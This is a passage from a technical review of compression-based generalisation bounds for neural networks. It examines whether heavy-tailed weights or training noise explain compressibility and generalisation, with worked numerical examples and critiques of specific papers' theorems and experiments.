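where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. The product of norms makes this limit very loose. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with standard initial weights for ReLU networks has a Frobenius norm of about 64, although such a layer leaves the length of a typical input roughly unchanged. For three of these layers and ε = 10%, the formula allows a change of about 87,000 times the length of the input.

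Heavy tails worsen this problem because they reduce the relative error by increasing the total norm, and the pruned weights need not be any smaller in absolute terms. In Wan and colleagues' setting, for example, the network's output could be the average of n units, each giving tanh(θᵢ · x), which always lies between −1 and 1. A tenth of the columns may hold almost the whole norm, but because each unit contributes at most 1/n, those columns can produce an output of at most 0.1. If the original output was 0.8, removing the other columns changes it by at least 0.7, however small the relative error in the weights. A classifier could still give the right answers if all its outputs shrank together, but a small relative error does not guarantee this.

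Berlyand and colleagues avoid the relative error altogether. For each training example s, let h be the input that reaches the layer and R the matrix that pruning removes. The size of the change in the network's outputs is then at most

L_s · ‖Rh‖_∞,

where ‖Rh‖_∞ is the largest entry of Rh in absolute value and L_s limits how much the later layers can amplify a change. As in Arora and colleagues' definition, the predicted class cannot change if the highest output leads the next by more than twice this amount. The difficulty is L_s, which they do not estimate for modern transformers. Their accuracy figures are therefore experimental results and do not come with a verified guarantee.

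### Wide networks without heavy tails

A network can be prunable without heavy tails. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, prove that some wide networks can lose most of the weights in suitable layers while their outputs barely change. They don't assume that the weights are independent, and their only assumption about the distribution of the inputs is a limit on input length. They do assume that no weight in a layer exceeds c/√n, where n is the larger of the layer's two dimensions and c is a constant. This rules out power-law weights, whose extremes grow relative to 1/√n as n increases.

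Their method replaces a weight w by w/p with probability p and by zero otherwise, so its average stays the same. At each step, it picks the weight for which this replacement affects the loss least on average. A simplified version for one layer, with independent replacements and no such ordering, shows why it works. Let the layer have n inputs and m outputs, with n at least as large as m, and let the input x have length at most 1. The change in one output has mean zero and variance

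((1 − p)/p) · Σⱼ wⱼ² xⱼ² ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · c²/n.

The average squared change, summed over the m outputs, is at most ((1 − p)/p) · c² · m/n. This goes to zero if the number of inputs grows much faster than the number of outputs, because the many small errors in each sum largely cancel.

The weights, by contrast, change a lot. With p = 0.1, the average squared change in a weight w is 9w², so the norm of the change is about three times the norm of the original weights. This would be a relative error of about 300% by the measure in Barsbey and colleagues' theorems, yet the layer computes nearly the same function.

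The guarantee covers only layers with far more inputs than outputs, and pairs of layers that expand the input greatly and then contract it. El Cheairi and colleagues measured the constants in their assumptions for TinyBERT, a small language model. With those values, p = 0.1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, a single layer would need about 24,000 times as many inputs as outputs. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle but does not explain why practical networks survive pruning.

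Their small-scale simulations support the general trend. In tests on house prices and small images of digits, they kept about 37% of the weights in the pruned layers. As the networks became wider, the change in the outputs from pruning, adjusted for the size of the weight matrices, fell steadily, and performance after pruning improved. Berlyand and colleagues saw a similar trend with model size. Removing half the weights lowered the accuracy of the image classifier DeiT-Tiny by 4.5 percentage points, but that of the larger DeiT-Base by only 1.7.

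Premise 2 requires only that heavy tails be sufficient for compressibility, so these results do not refute it. But they mean that a network's ability to survive heavy pruning is poor evidence that its weights have heavy tails, since width and the cancelling of errors can also let it survive.

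## Why a short description limits the generalisation gap

Premise 3 rests on the scarcity of short descriptions, and the proof applies to any kind of classifier.

### From one classifier to many

Take a classifier g that someone chose before looking at the training data. Let R(g) be its error on new data and R̂(g) its error on n independent training examples. Each example is like the toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(g), and R̂(g) is the share of wrong tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share falls far below the true probability:

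P(R(g) − R̂(g) ≥ τ) ≤ e^(−2nτ²).

To prove the bound, let dᵢ be R(g) − 1 if g gets example i wrong and R(g) if it gets it right. Each dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, and the gap is at least τ when the dᵢ add up to at least nτ. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−snτ) times the nth power of the mean of e^(sdᵢ), for any s > 0. That mean is at most e^(s²/8), so choosing s = 4τ gives a bound of e^(−2nτ²). With 50,000 examples, the chance of a gap of one percentage point or more is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

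Training picks its classifier after seeing the data, so the inequality does not apply to the result directly. The remedy is to cover every classifier that training could have picked. If there are N of them, listed in advance, the chance that at least one has a gap of τ or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, N · e^(−2nτ²). Setting this sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for τ gives the *union bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list satisfies

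R(g) ≤ R̂(g) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Apart from the δ term, this is the counting formula used earlier, with ln N = q ln r for q parameters with r levels each. The choice of δ hardly matters, since lowering it from 5% to one in a million adds only 11 to the numerator.

The classifiers need not all have descriptions of the same length. Suppose each has a binary code of ℓ(g) bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−ℓ(g)) then add up to at most 1, so we can give each classifier the share δ · 2^(−ℓ(g)) of the failure probability. The same steps lead to

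R(g) ≤ R̂(g) + √((ℓ(g) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The argument works for anything that depends on the data only through a short message. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies it to AI agents that improve a model by repeatedly checking it against a validation set.

### How short the description must be

If a compressed network has q = 5,000 weights, each set to one of r = 16 levels, then q ln r is about 13,900. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap is at most √(13,900/100,000), or about 0.37.

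This count assumes that the positions of the 5,000 weights were known before training. Magnitude pruning chooses them afterwards, so the description must record them. For a network of 9 million weights, about the size of the smallest that Barsbey and colleagues pruned, the positions take 61,000 bits, three times as many as the values. This adds about 42,500 to the numerator and raises the limit to 0.75.

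If compression keeps 0.1% of the weights, or about 9,400, the limit on the generalisation gap reaches 100%. At that fraction, the earlier heavy-tailed examples with α = 3 have a relative compression error of 85% to 95%.

The bound is vacuous once the description exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example, or 18 kilobytes for CIFAR-10. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the description can be no longer than about 180 bytes.

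### The margin and the helper string

Arora and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem about a trained network f. Let R̂_γ(f) be the *margin error*, the share of training examples on which the output for the correct class does not lead every other output by more than γ. Suppose f is (γ, S)-compressible using classifiers with q parameters of r levels each. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, with high probability, one of these classifiers, g, satisfies

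R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + O(√(q log r / n)).

The margin connects g's training error to f. Compression changes each output by at most γ, so g still classifies an example correctly if f scores the correct class more than 2γ above every other class. The factor of 2 only changes a constant. Anyone who has built g can measure its training error directly and doesn't need the margin. If compression fails on a small share of the training examples, the limit rises by that share.

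In their main algorithm, the helper string consists of k random matrices M₁, …, M_k filled with +1s and −1s, which add nothing to the count. To store a weight matrix W, the algorithm multiplies W entry by entry with each Mⱼ, adds up the products to get a number zⱼ, and keeps only z₁, …, z_k. The decoder rebuilds

Ŵ = (1/k) Σ zⱼMⱼ,

which equals W on average. For any fixed vectors u and v, the error in uᵀŴv is at most ε‖W‖_F‖u‖‖v‖, except with probability η, when k is about log(1/η)/ε². The size of W does not appear in this formula, so a very large matrix needs no more stored numbers than a small one for the same ε.

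### The bound from low rank

Truncating the singular values gives a bound that depends on the spectrum. As shown earlier, removing the singular values below δσ₁ leaves at most s/δ² of them, where s is the stable rank, so a layer of width h needs about 2hs/δ² parameters. We still need to determine how small δ must be.

In the worst case, every later layer multiplies the error by its own largest singular value. For a network with L layers and inputs of length at most B, Arora and colleagues keep the total change in the output below γ by choosing

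δ = γ / (3BL · ∏ σ₁(Wᵢ)).

Putting this into the counting bound gives a gap of order

√( hL²B² · ∏ σ₁(Wᵢ)² · Σ sᵢ / (γ²n) ),

leaving out logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 by another method.

Heavy spectral tails seem to help here, because a large top singular value lowers the stable rank. But it also raises the product. Since σ₁²s is the squared Frobenius norm, layer i contributes

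‖Wᵢ‖_F² · ∏_{j≠i} σ₁(Wⱼ)²

to the numerator. With the Frobenius norms held fixed, a larger top singular value in one layer leaves that layer's own term unchanged and increases the terms of all the others. Unless the margin grows too, concentrating the norm in the top singular values makes this bound worse.

The product also makes the bound extremely loose. For ten layers of width 1,000, each with stable rank 10 and largest singular value 2, and with B equal to γ, the squared product is about a million and the formula allows a gap of more than a million per cent. A bound based only on counting the ten million weights at 16 levels each would allow about 1,700%.

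### Replacing the product with noise stability

The product of norms gives how much errors would grow if each one pointed in exactly the direction that the later layers stretch most. Arora and colleagues measured what happens to errors in practice by adding Gaussian noise at various layers of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The noise started at 10% of the length of the layer's input, and its relative size shrank quickly as it passed through later layers.

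Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, whereas real inputs may lie mostly along directions with large singular values. The *layer cushion* measures this advantage. It is the largest μ for which

‖Wv‖ ≥ μ‖W‖_F‖v‖

for every v that reaches the layer from a training example. For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), μ is 0.95 if all inputs are multiples of (1, 1), and only 0.32 if they are multiples of (1, −1). A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random numbers has a value of about 0.03 for a typical input.

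The cushion is at most 1/√s, where s is the stable rank. A heavy-tailed spectrum with a low stable rank therefore allows a large cushion, but only if the inputs align with the top singular directions.

Compression with random matrices leaves an error that behaves like Gaussian noise, so the later layers damp it too. For fully connected networks, the resulting limit on the gap (Theorem 4.1) is of order

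√( c²L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μᵢ²μᵢ→²) / (γ²n) ).

Here μᵢ→ is a similar cushion for the layers after layer i, and c limits how much the non-linear function φ shrinks its input. The product of norms no longer appears, but the theorem holds only if the later layers respond almost linearly to small noise. The researchers checked this condition on VGG-19.

A version of the bound for convolutional layers gave mixed results on VGG-19. One layer with 2.36 million weights counts as 23,000 parameters, or about 1%. Another with 590,000 weights counts as 3.5 million, which is worse than counting its weights directly. These figures omit constants, logarithms and the depth of the network. The bound is many orders of magnitude smaller than earlier norm-based bounds, but *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* classes it as vacuous even for handwritten digits.

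The cushion distinguishes learning from memorising. When Arora and colleagues trained one AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with shuffled labels, both fitted the training data perfectly. The network trained on true labels had larger cushions and lower values of c, as expected from the bound.

### The compressed network and the original

Theorem 2.1 limits the error of g, but people want to understand the network f. The two networks nearly agree on the training examples but may disagree everywhere else. Suppose g is simple and accurate, and f matches g on the training images but is wrong on every other image. Then f is (0, S)-compressible, and its error on new data is 100%. Extending the theorem to f therefore requires a further assumption.

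The low-rank bound already covers the original network because it limits the change in the output for every input of length at most B. The product of norms also comes from this worst-case guarantee.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, assume that training can produce only a restricted set of networks. They split the generalisation gap of the trained network f into the gap of its compressed version g and the difference between the two gaps. The gap of g is limited because g belongs to a small class. To bound the difference, they take all the functions f − g that are small on average and measure how closely these functions can fit random signs attached to the examples. If the fit is always poor, the two gaps must be similar.

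This works only if the class of possible trained networks is small enough. One of their conditions is that the singular values of every weight matrix fall off as a power law:

σⱼ ≤ V · j^(−p), with p > 1/2,

where σⱼ is the jth largest. They cite Martin and Mahoney's measurements in support. Under this condition, the gap grows with the square root of the number of nodes, not of the number of weights, which is a large saving in wide networks.

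Of the bounds in this section, this one comes closest to assuming heavy tails. If the singular values follow the power law exactly, the spectral exponent is a = 1 + 1/(2p), so p > 1/2 means a < 2. In this range, truncation has a vanishing error and HT-SR classifies the matrix as over-fitted. A finite matrix with a larger spectral exponent still satisfies the inequality if V is large enough, but a larger V loosens the bound.

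*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) places the extra condition on the compression method. The method may use randomness independent of the data, and it must nearly preserve f's output at any given input, whether or not that input was in the training set, with probability at least 1 − 1/n. It may fail at inputs where certain measured quantities, such as the reciprocal of the cushion, are large. The counterexample above does not meet this condition. A compressed version would have to preserve both the right answers on the training images and the wrong answers elsewhere, so it would have to record which images were in the training set.

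Using random matrices as the compression method, they prove for fully connected networks that

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + O(Δ + √(R̂_γ(f) · Δ)),

where Δ is essentially the expression under the square root in the noise-stability bound. When every training example has a margin above γ, the gap is of order Δ instead of √Δ. If Δ is 0.01, this means 1% instead of 10%, apart from constants. The condition that later layers respond almost linearly remains, and it must hold on every training example.

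Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, measure how often the two networks differ. If f is wrong on some input, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(g) + P(f and g disagree).

A compression bound limits the first term. They estimate the second by counting disagreements on extra inputs that neither network used in training. This requires no labels and no assumptions about f, and it gives actual numbers. They point out that the bound of Suzuki and colleagues, by contrast, contains constants that nobody can compute.

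With 99% confidence, the error of a network for handwritten digits was at most 3.45%, and its test error was 0.50%. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%, the upper bound was 35%. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹%.

But compression contributes little to these results. The compressed CIFAR-10 network started from one already trained on half of the training data, and the bound counts only the later change, which takes about 30 bytes to encode and improved the network marginally at best. The tightest limits, 1.79% for digits and 17.4% for CIFAR-10, came from networks with the same architecture as the originals but uncompressed weights, trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. If the extra data had labels, one could test f directly, and with 10,000 examples Hoeffding's inequality would put the true error at most 1.5 percentage points above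 the measured error, with the same confidence.

### How tight the bounds have become

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* gave the first non-vacuous bound for a network on ImageNet, using ordinary engineering methods. The bound applies to MobileNet, a small image classifier, after 67% of its weights were pruned and the rest quantised. Describing the compressed network, including the positions of the remaining weights, took 452 KiB. Adding a little noise to these weights barely affected performance, so they did not need to be specified exactly, which saved another 102 KiB. The final bound on the error was 96.5%, while the pruned network's measured error was about 40%.

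The square-root formula would have given an error bound of more than 120%. The researchers used a sharper inequality, whose bound always stays below 100% unless the training error is 100%. Random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time with 1,000 classes, is a more demanding comparison than 100%.

They also proved that, conversely, if a training method tends to overfit, its networks have a minimum average description length that grows with the number of examples. Such networks make fewer errors on training examples than on new ones, so they must contain information about which examples they were trained on. Random labels are the clearest case. Anyone with the images and a network that fits 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels can recover all the labels, so the network's description needs at least 166,000 bits on average, more than the 144,000 bits at which the square-root bound is already vacuous.

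Moderate pruning does not reveal this difference. The researchers trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with various shares of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Beyond that point, networks trained with a larger share of random labels deteriorated faster.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained much shorter descriptions by restricting training itself. They write the D weights of a network as

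θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix, and w is a list of d numbers, with d far smaller than D. Training changes only w, so the description consists of a quantised version of w. For handwritten digits, it shrank from 6.2 kilobytes to 0.38. The table compares their limits on the error with those from pruning and quantisation, at 95% confidence.

| Data | Random guessing | Pruning and quantisation | Training only w |
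|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The limits depend on structure in the data, as one would hope. When the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled, the limit was 100% for every choice of d.

Training the starting point on part of the data lowers the error bound to 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues argue that such figures explain little, because the bound doesn't account for what the network learned from that part of the data. They found that it is little more than an ordinary test on held-out data. The same criticism applies to the compressed networks in *Bound to Disagree*.

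Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to language models, because the tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) are not independent. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use an inequality that allows for this dependence and for the variance of the loss. They study models with a fixed ratio of weights to training tokens, which is the most efficient use of computing power. As these models grow, the variance of the loss and the quantisation error both fall, so the bound becomes tighter.

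Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a simplified form of this bound. For a slightly smoothed version of the model, the loss per token on new text exceeds the training loss by at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

Here C is approximately the description length in bits, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the number of training tokens. V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ depends on the variance of the loss. With 20 training tokens per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, the terms without Σ come to about 2.0 at 4 bits per weight and 0.64 at 1 bit per weight. For comparison, uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8.

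Quantisation cannot go far below one bit per weight, however little the weights have learned. Requential coding avoids this limit by describing the training process instead of the weights:

1. A model called the student generates possible training samples from its own predictions, using a random number generator that the decoder can reproduce.
2. A second model, the teacher, which has learned from real data, selects one of the samples.
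3. The student trains on that sample, and the description records only which one it was.

The decoder repeats the same steps without the teacher. Each selection takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions, and the total number of bits does not depend directly on the number of weights.

With this method, larger models reached a given loss with shorter descriptions. The bounds also became tighter with model size, whether the amount of data was fixed or set at 20 tokens per weight. This removes a weakness of the random-subspace bounds, which are tighter for smaller models even though larger ones tend to generalise better. With 20 tokens per weight, the bounds were also tighter than the bound for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened,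 although the training loss kept falling.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or any other model trained directly on real text, so a guarantee for the compressed network still doesn't carry over to the original. The researchers also calculate the description's length without producing the description, because encoding could take exponentially long.

None of these numerical bounds assumes heavy tails. They depend on the length of a particular description, so the distribution of the weights matters only if it makes that description shorter. Batch noise, which may cause heavy tails, also made little difference to the bounds. Lotfi and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with SGD and with full-dataset gradients, which have no batch noise, and obtained limits of 74.7% and 75.3% respectively. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* leaves open which properties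 make heavy pruning possible, and heavy tails may be one of them.

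## Generalisation bounds that start from heavy-tailed weights

In 2021, two groups derived compression bounds from heavy-tailed weights. Both used Arora and colleagues' method of compressing the network and counting the parameters that remain. A separate line of work starts from heavy tails in the training noise.

### Keeping the large weights and replacing the rest

In *Compressing Heavy-Tailed Weight Matrices for Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Shin (2021) assumes that the entries of each weight matrix W are independent draws from a pure power law with tail index α and smallest value w_m.

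1. Choose a threshold τ above w_m. Put the entries above τ in a matrix B and the others in a matrix A.
2. Keep B, and replace A with √t · G, where G contains independent standard Gaussian numbers and t sets their variance.
3. Count the entries in B.

The noise adds nothing to the count, because one can draw G before looking at the data and use it as a helper string. An entry exceeds τ with probability (w_m/τ)^α, so a matrix with N entries keeps about N(w_m/τ)^α of them. For fixed vectors u and v, Shin limits the change in uᵀWv to ε‖u‖‖v‖, except with probability η, where

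ε = √(2(τ² + t) ln(3/η)).

If the L layers keep k₁, …, k_L entries, the error of the compressed network g satisfies

R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ(√((k₁ + … + k_L)/n)),

where R̂_γ(f) is the original network's margin error, n is the number of training examples, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms.

The proof of the formula for ε mistakenly treats the square of a sum as the sum of the squares. This matters because all the weights in the model are positive, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with α = 3, w_m = 1, τ = 10, t = 1 and all the entries of u and v equal, the formula with η = 1% limits the change to 34‖u‖‖v‖, but the actual change is about 1,485‖u‖‖v‖. The formula holds if the weights are independent and symmetric around zero, which is also more realistic. In that case the error is smallest at t = 0, so ordinary magnitude pruning does at least as well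 as adding noise.

A more serious difficulty is that τ must be very small. To stop errors from growing in later layers, ε must be at most about ‖W‖_F · μμ→/(6cL), where μ, μ→ and c are the cushions and the contraction constant from Arora and colleagues' bound. In a layer of width h, μ→ is at most 1/√h. For a five-layer network of width 1,000 with 50,000 training examples, τ must therefore stay below about 0.14 times the root-mean-square weight, even if everything else is as favourable as possible. In a pure power law with α = 3, the smallest weight is 0.58 times the root-mean-square weight, so no weight is small enough to be replaced under the proof's conditions.

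Despite the paper's title, Shin does not calculate the bound for any network, so no numerical result supports the claim that it is non-vacuous. Shin also concedes that trained weights are probably not independent, but suggests that the large entries may carry most of the correlations, in which case the method preserves them.

The bound does not favour heavy tails either. Shin remarks that it is lower for larger α, since fewer entries then exceed the threshold. This is compatible with the result from compressed sensing, which seems to contradict it, because the two hold different quantities fixed. The table shows what happens to a million draws from a pure power law starting at 1 when the threshold is 10.

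| | α = 1.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights kept | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Relative compression error if the rest become zero | 15% | 95% |

Shin limits the absolute size of the weights that compression removes, so fewer weights have to be kept when the tail is lighter. Barsbey and colleagues limit the relative error, which is much smaller when the tail is heavier.

Heavy tails might still help through the layer cushions. In the final layers of 43 pre-trained networks, Shin found that a smaller fitted α tended to go with a lower stable rank, which allows a larger layer cushion. Shin leaves that connection unproven.

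### The test on twelve networks

Shin tested the compression on 12 pre-trained image classifiers, changing only the final layer. The rule kept entries larger than one standard deviation and replaced the others by Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the layer. The table gives five of the results, averaged over ten repetitions. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

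| Network and data | Fitted α | Original accuracy | Compressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40, SVHN | 1.39 | 96.99% | 96.99% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 3.02 | 95.32% | 94.74% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.22 | 93.90% | 89.19% |
| ResNet-20, SVHN | 3.34 | 96.60% | 94.60% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.65 | 96.24% | 95.78% |

Apart from the two ResNet-20 networks, none of the 12 lost more than 0.63 percentage points. Only one had a fitted α below 2, so for most of these layers the replacement caused little loss even without infinite-variance weights.

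The test provides little evidence about the bound, which counts the weights in every layer. In ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, the final layer has 640 of the network's roughly 270,000 weights. Even if compression removed all 640, the bound would still allow a gap of about √(270,000/50,000), or 230%, before constants and logarithms. The networks are also convolutional, whereas the theorem covers fully connected ones.

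### The bound from magnitude pruning

Barsbey and colleagues prune each layer by magnitude and prove a bound for the pruned network (Theorem 5). It assumes that pruning to a kept fraction κ gives a relative compression error of at most ε in every layer, except with a small probability. In slightly simplified notation, the bound is

R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (12Λρ + √d) · √((κ + e_κ) ln n / n).

| Symbol | Meaning |
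|---|---|
| d | The number of weights before pruning |
| ρ | A limit that the norm of all the weights exceeds only with small probability |
| Λ | A limit on how fast a smoothed version of the loss can change as the weights change |
| e_κ | An extra cost, mainly for recording which weights survive |
| γ | The margin the original network needs so that pruning does not change its predictions |

The dependence on κ comes from the counting argument. The pruned network has κd weights, and the proof covers their possible values with a grid that becomes finer as n grows. The number of levels per weight grows with n, so ln n replaces ln r in the earlier formula. The logarithm of the number of networks is proportional to κd, so the limit on the gap is proportional to √κ. If we ignore e_κ and hold the other quantities fixed, keeping a quarter as many weights halves the limit.

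The bound is far too loose to be useful for the networks in the experiments. The smallest has 9.2 million weights and was trained on 50,000 images. At κ = 0.1, the factor √(κd ln n / n) is about 14 without e_κ, which would allow a gap of 1,400%, and 19 with it. To bring the factor below 1, pruning would have to leave fewer than about 4,600 weights, or about 1,300 with e_κ included. That network is convolutional, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. For the fully connected networks, which have 14 to 27 million weights, the factor is between 16 and 24 without e_κ.

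The term with Λ and ρ is much larger still, because Λ contains a product of layer norms:

Λ = √2 · BL · (2ρ/√L)^(L−1) / τ,

where B is the maximum input length and τ now sets how much the loss is smoothed. Suppose that a network has five layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 64, and that B = τ = 1. At κ = 0.1, this term adds about 15 billion to the bound. Heavy tails make it worse by raising ρ. For independent weights of a fixed scale with α below 2, the norm grows as d^(1/α), compared with √d for Gaussian weights.

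Corollary 1 deals with this growth by assuming that the weights follow stable laws whose spread shrinks as d^(−(1/2+1/α)). The bound then becomes

R(g) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (aσ₀^L/τ + 1) · √((κ + e_κ) d ln n / n),

where σ₀ is a constant that sets the overall scale, and a depends only on B and L. The factor of 14 remains, and the assumption is very restrictive. For α = 1.95, a typical weight shrinks roughly as 1/d, whereas standard initial weights in square layers shrink only as d^(−1/4). The norm of the whole network then falls roughly as 1/√d, so its outputs go to zero. Meanwhile, the required margin is

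γ = τ + b_ε σ₀^L √d / τ,

where b_ε depends on ε, B and L. For a fixed ε, this margin grows at least as fast as d^(1/4), whatever the value of τ. In a large enough network of this kind, no training example has the required margin, so the margin error is 100% and the bound is vacuous.

Barsbey and colleagues also prove a bound on the generalisation gap of the original, unpruned network (Theorem 7). Compressibility reduces only the part of the bound containing Λ and ρ. However well the network compresses, the bound never falls below 2√(d ln n / n), which is about 89 for the network with 9.2 million weights.

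Neither theorem contains α directly. A heavier tail would tighten the bound if it allowed a smaller κ at the same relative error, but the researchers only partly justify that condition. They compare two tail indices, but the comparison is informative only for norms with an exponent p below the tail index. The bound uses p = 2, where both relative errors go to zero in the limit, and they acknowledge that they cannot use the comparison in their framework.

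### Tail index and test accuracy

The experiments provide more direct evidence. Among the 215 trained networks that Barsbey and colleagues report on, those with the highest average α (the lightest tails) consistently had the worst test accuracy. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so the lightest-tailed ones also had the largest generalisation gaps.

This agrees with the argument, but as in the pruning tests, the ratio η/b varied together with the tails and could improve test accuracy in some other way. *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that links η/b to test performance through flat minima, regions where the loss changes little as the weights move. That explanation used Gaussian noise and needed no heavy tails. When Wan and colleagues deliberately added heavy-tailed noise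 in their experiments, test accuracy fell. A cleaner test would vary the tail while holding η/b fixed.

### The dimension of the training path

Şimşekli and colleagues link heavy tails to generalisation without pruning. They consider how complicated a path the weights trace during training. If a few small balls cover the path, training visits only a few noticeably different networks, and the counting argument applies to those.

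The dimension of a set measures how quickly the number of balls needed to cover it grows as the balls shrink. A line segment takes about r^(−1) balls of radius r, so it has dimension 1, and a flat square takes about r^(−2), so it has dimension 2. Rough sets can have dimensions in between. The path of Brownian motion, the continuous random walk driven by Gaussian noise, has dimension 2 in any space of two or more dimensions.

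A process driven by stable noise with tail index α has a path of dimension α. In a short time Δ, it typically moves a distance of about Δ^(1/α), so it stays within a distance r for a time of about r^α. Covering the path over one unit of time therefore takes about r^(−α) balls of radius r. Heavier-tailed noise, which has a smaller α, moves the weights in occasional large jumps. The path skips the space between the ends of each jump, so it fills less space. Here α describes the noise in training, not the entries of a finished matrix.

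Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and B and changes by at most K times the distance that the weights move. Under further conditions, the gap everywhere on the path is at most

B · √((2α ln(nK²) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough. The number of weights does not appear. With 50,000 examples, B = K = 1 and the small δ term ignored, the limit is 2.5% for α = 1.5. It is only slightly higher, 2.9%, for Brownian motion, which has no heavy tail. The low dimension of any such path accounts for most of the result.

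It is hard to determine how large n must be, because the path depends on the training data and the counting argument must cover every path that any dataset could produce. Şimşekli and colleagues assume that there are only countably many possible examples, because combining countably many sets does not raise this kind of dimension. But it can greatly increase the number of balls needed to cover them. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 have dimension 0, but covering them with finitely many short intervals takes as many as covering the whole line segment. A further regularity condition excludes such cases, but the required n is still unknown, which the researchers list as a limitation.

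Their second theorem uses the dimension of a single path but adds a constant M that measures how strongly the path depends on the data. They concede that the underlying condition is hard to verify, and they corrected the theorem and its proof after publication. With α = 1.5 and the same values as before, the corrected limit is about 15%, even without the term containing M.

The tail index enters the bound only because the theory approximates SGD with a continuous process. SGD itself takes separate steps, so a run visits a finite set of points, which has dimension 0. If straight lines join the points, the path has dimension 1, regardless of the noise.

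Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG image classifiers with 4 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size. They estimated α for each layer from the weights during the last pass through the training data, and used the largest value as the dimension. The estimated dimension correlated strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy. The four-layer networks had the fewest weights but the highest estimated dimension and the largest gaps. Some estimates exceeded 2, the maximum for a stable law. The researchers attribute this to the estimator. Depth, learning rate and batch size all changed along with α, so this evidence has the same weakness as the test-accuracy result of Barsbey and colleagues.

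### Joining dimension to compression

Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, show that dimension and compressibility can enter the same bound. They use rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression when small errors are allowed. Let W be the trained weights, which are random because the data and the training method are. The rate–distortion function RD(ε) is the least information that a simplified version Ŵ must contain about W to be within a distance ε of it on average. Their bound on the average gap is

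|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² · RD(ε/(2K)) / n) + ε,

where σ limits how much the loss varies between examples and K has the same meaning as before. A larger ε makes the description shorter but adds directly to the bound.

At ε = 0, this becomes an older bound based on the information that the weights contain about the training data. That information is often infinite for continuous weights. For example, if training averages n Gaussian vectors, each with 100 coordinates of variance 1, the average contains infinite information about the data. But if the loss changes by at most the squared distance that the weights move, allowing a small error gives a bound of 200/n, or 0.4% for 50,000 examples.

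Dimension appears when ε becomes small. If RD(ε) grows as D ln(1/ε), then D is called the rate–distortion dimension, and for large enough n the average gap is at most

√(4σ² D ln(nK²) / n).

These bounds apply to both the original network and its compressed version. Sefidgaran and colleagues achieve this by defining the compression error as the difference between the two networks' generalisation gaps. They also compress many independent training runs together, so only the average error has to be small. However, the bound depends on the distribution of W over all possible datasets, which cannot be determined from a single trained network.

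Heavy tails do not lower this bound by themselves. If W has an ordinary probability density, D equals the number of weights, whether the density is Gaussian or heavy-tailed. With 9.2 million weights, 50,000 examples, σ = ½ and K = 1, the bound is about 4,500%. It would be useful only if training concentrated the weights near a set of much lower dimension.

### When heavier-tailed noise helps and when it harms

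The path-dimension bound always falls as the tail gets heavier, but later theorists found a less consistent effect. In *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Raj, Barsbey and colleagues (2022) were partly responding to experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, who describe the relation between tail index and generalisation as only partly monotonic.

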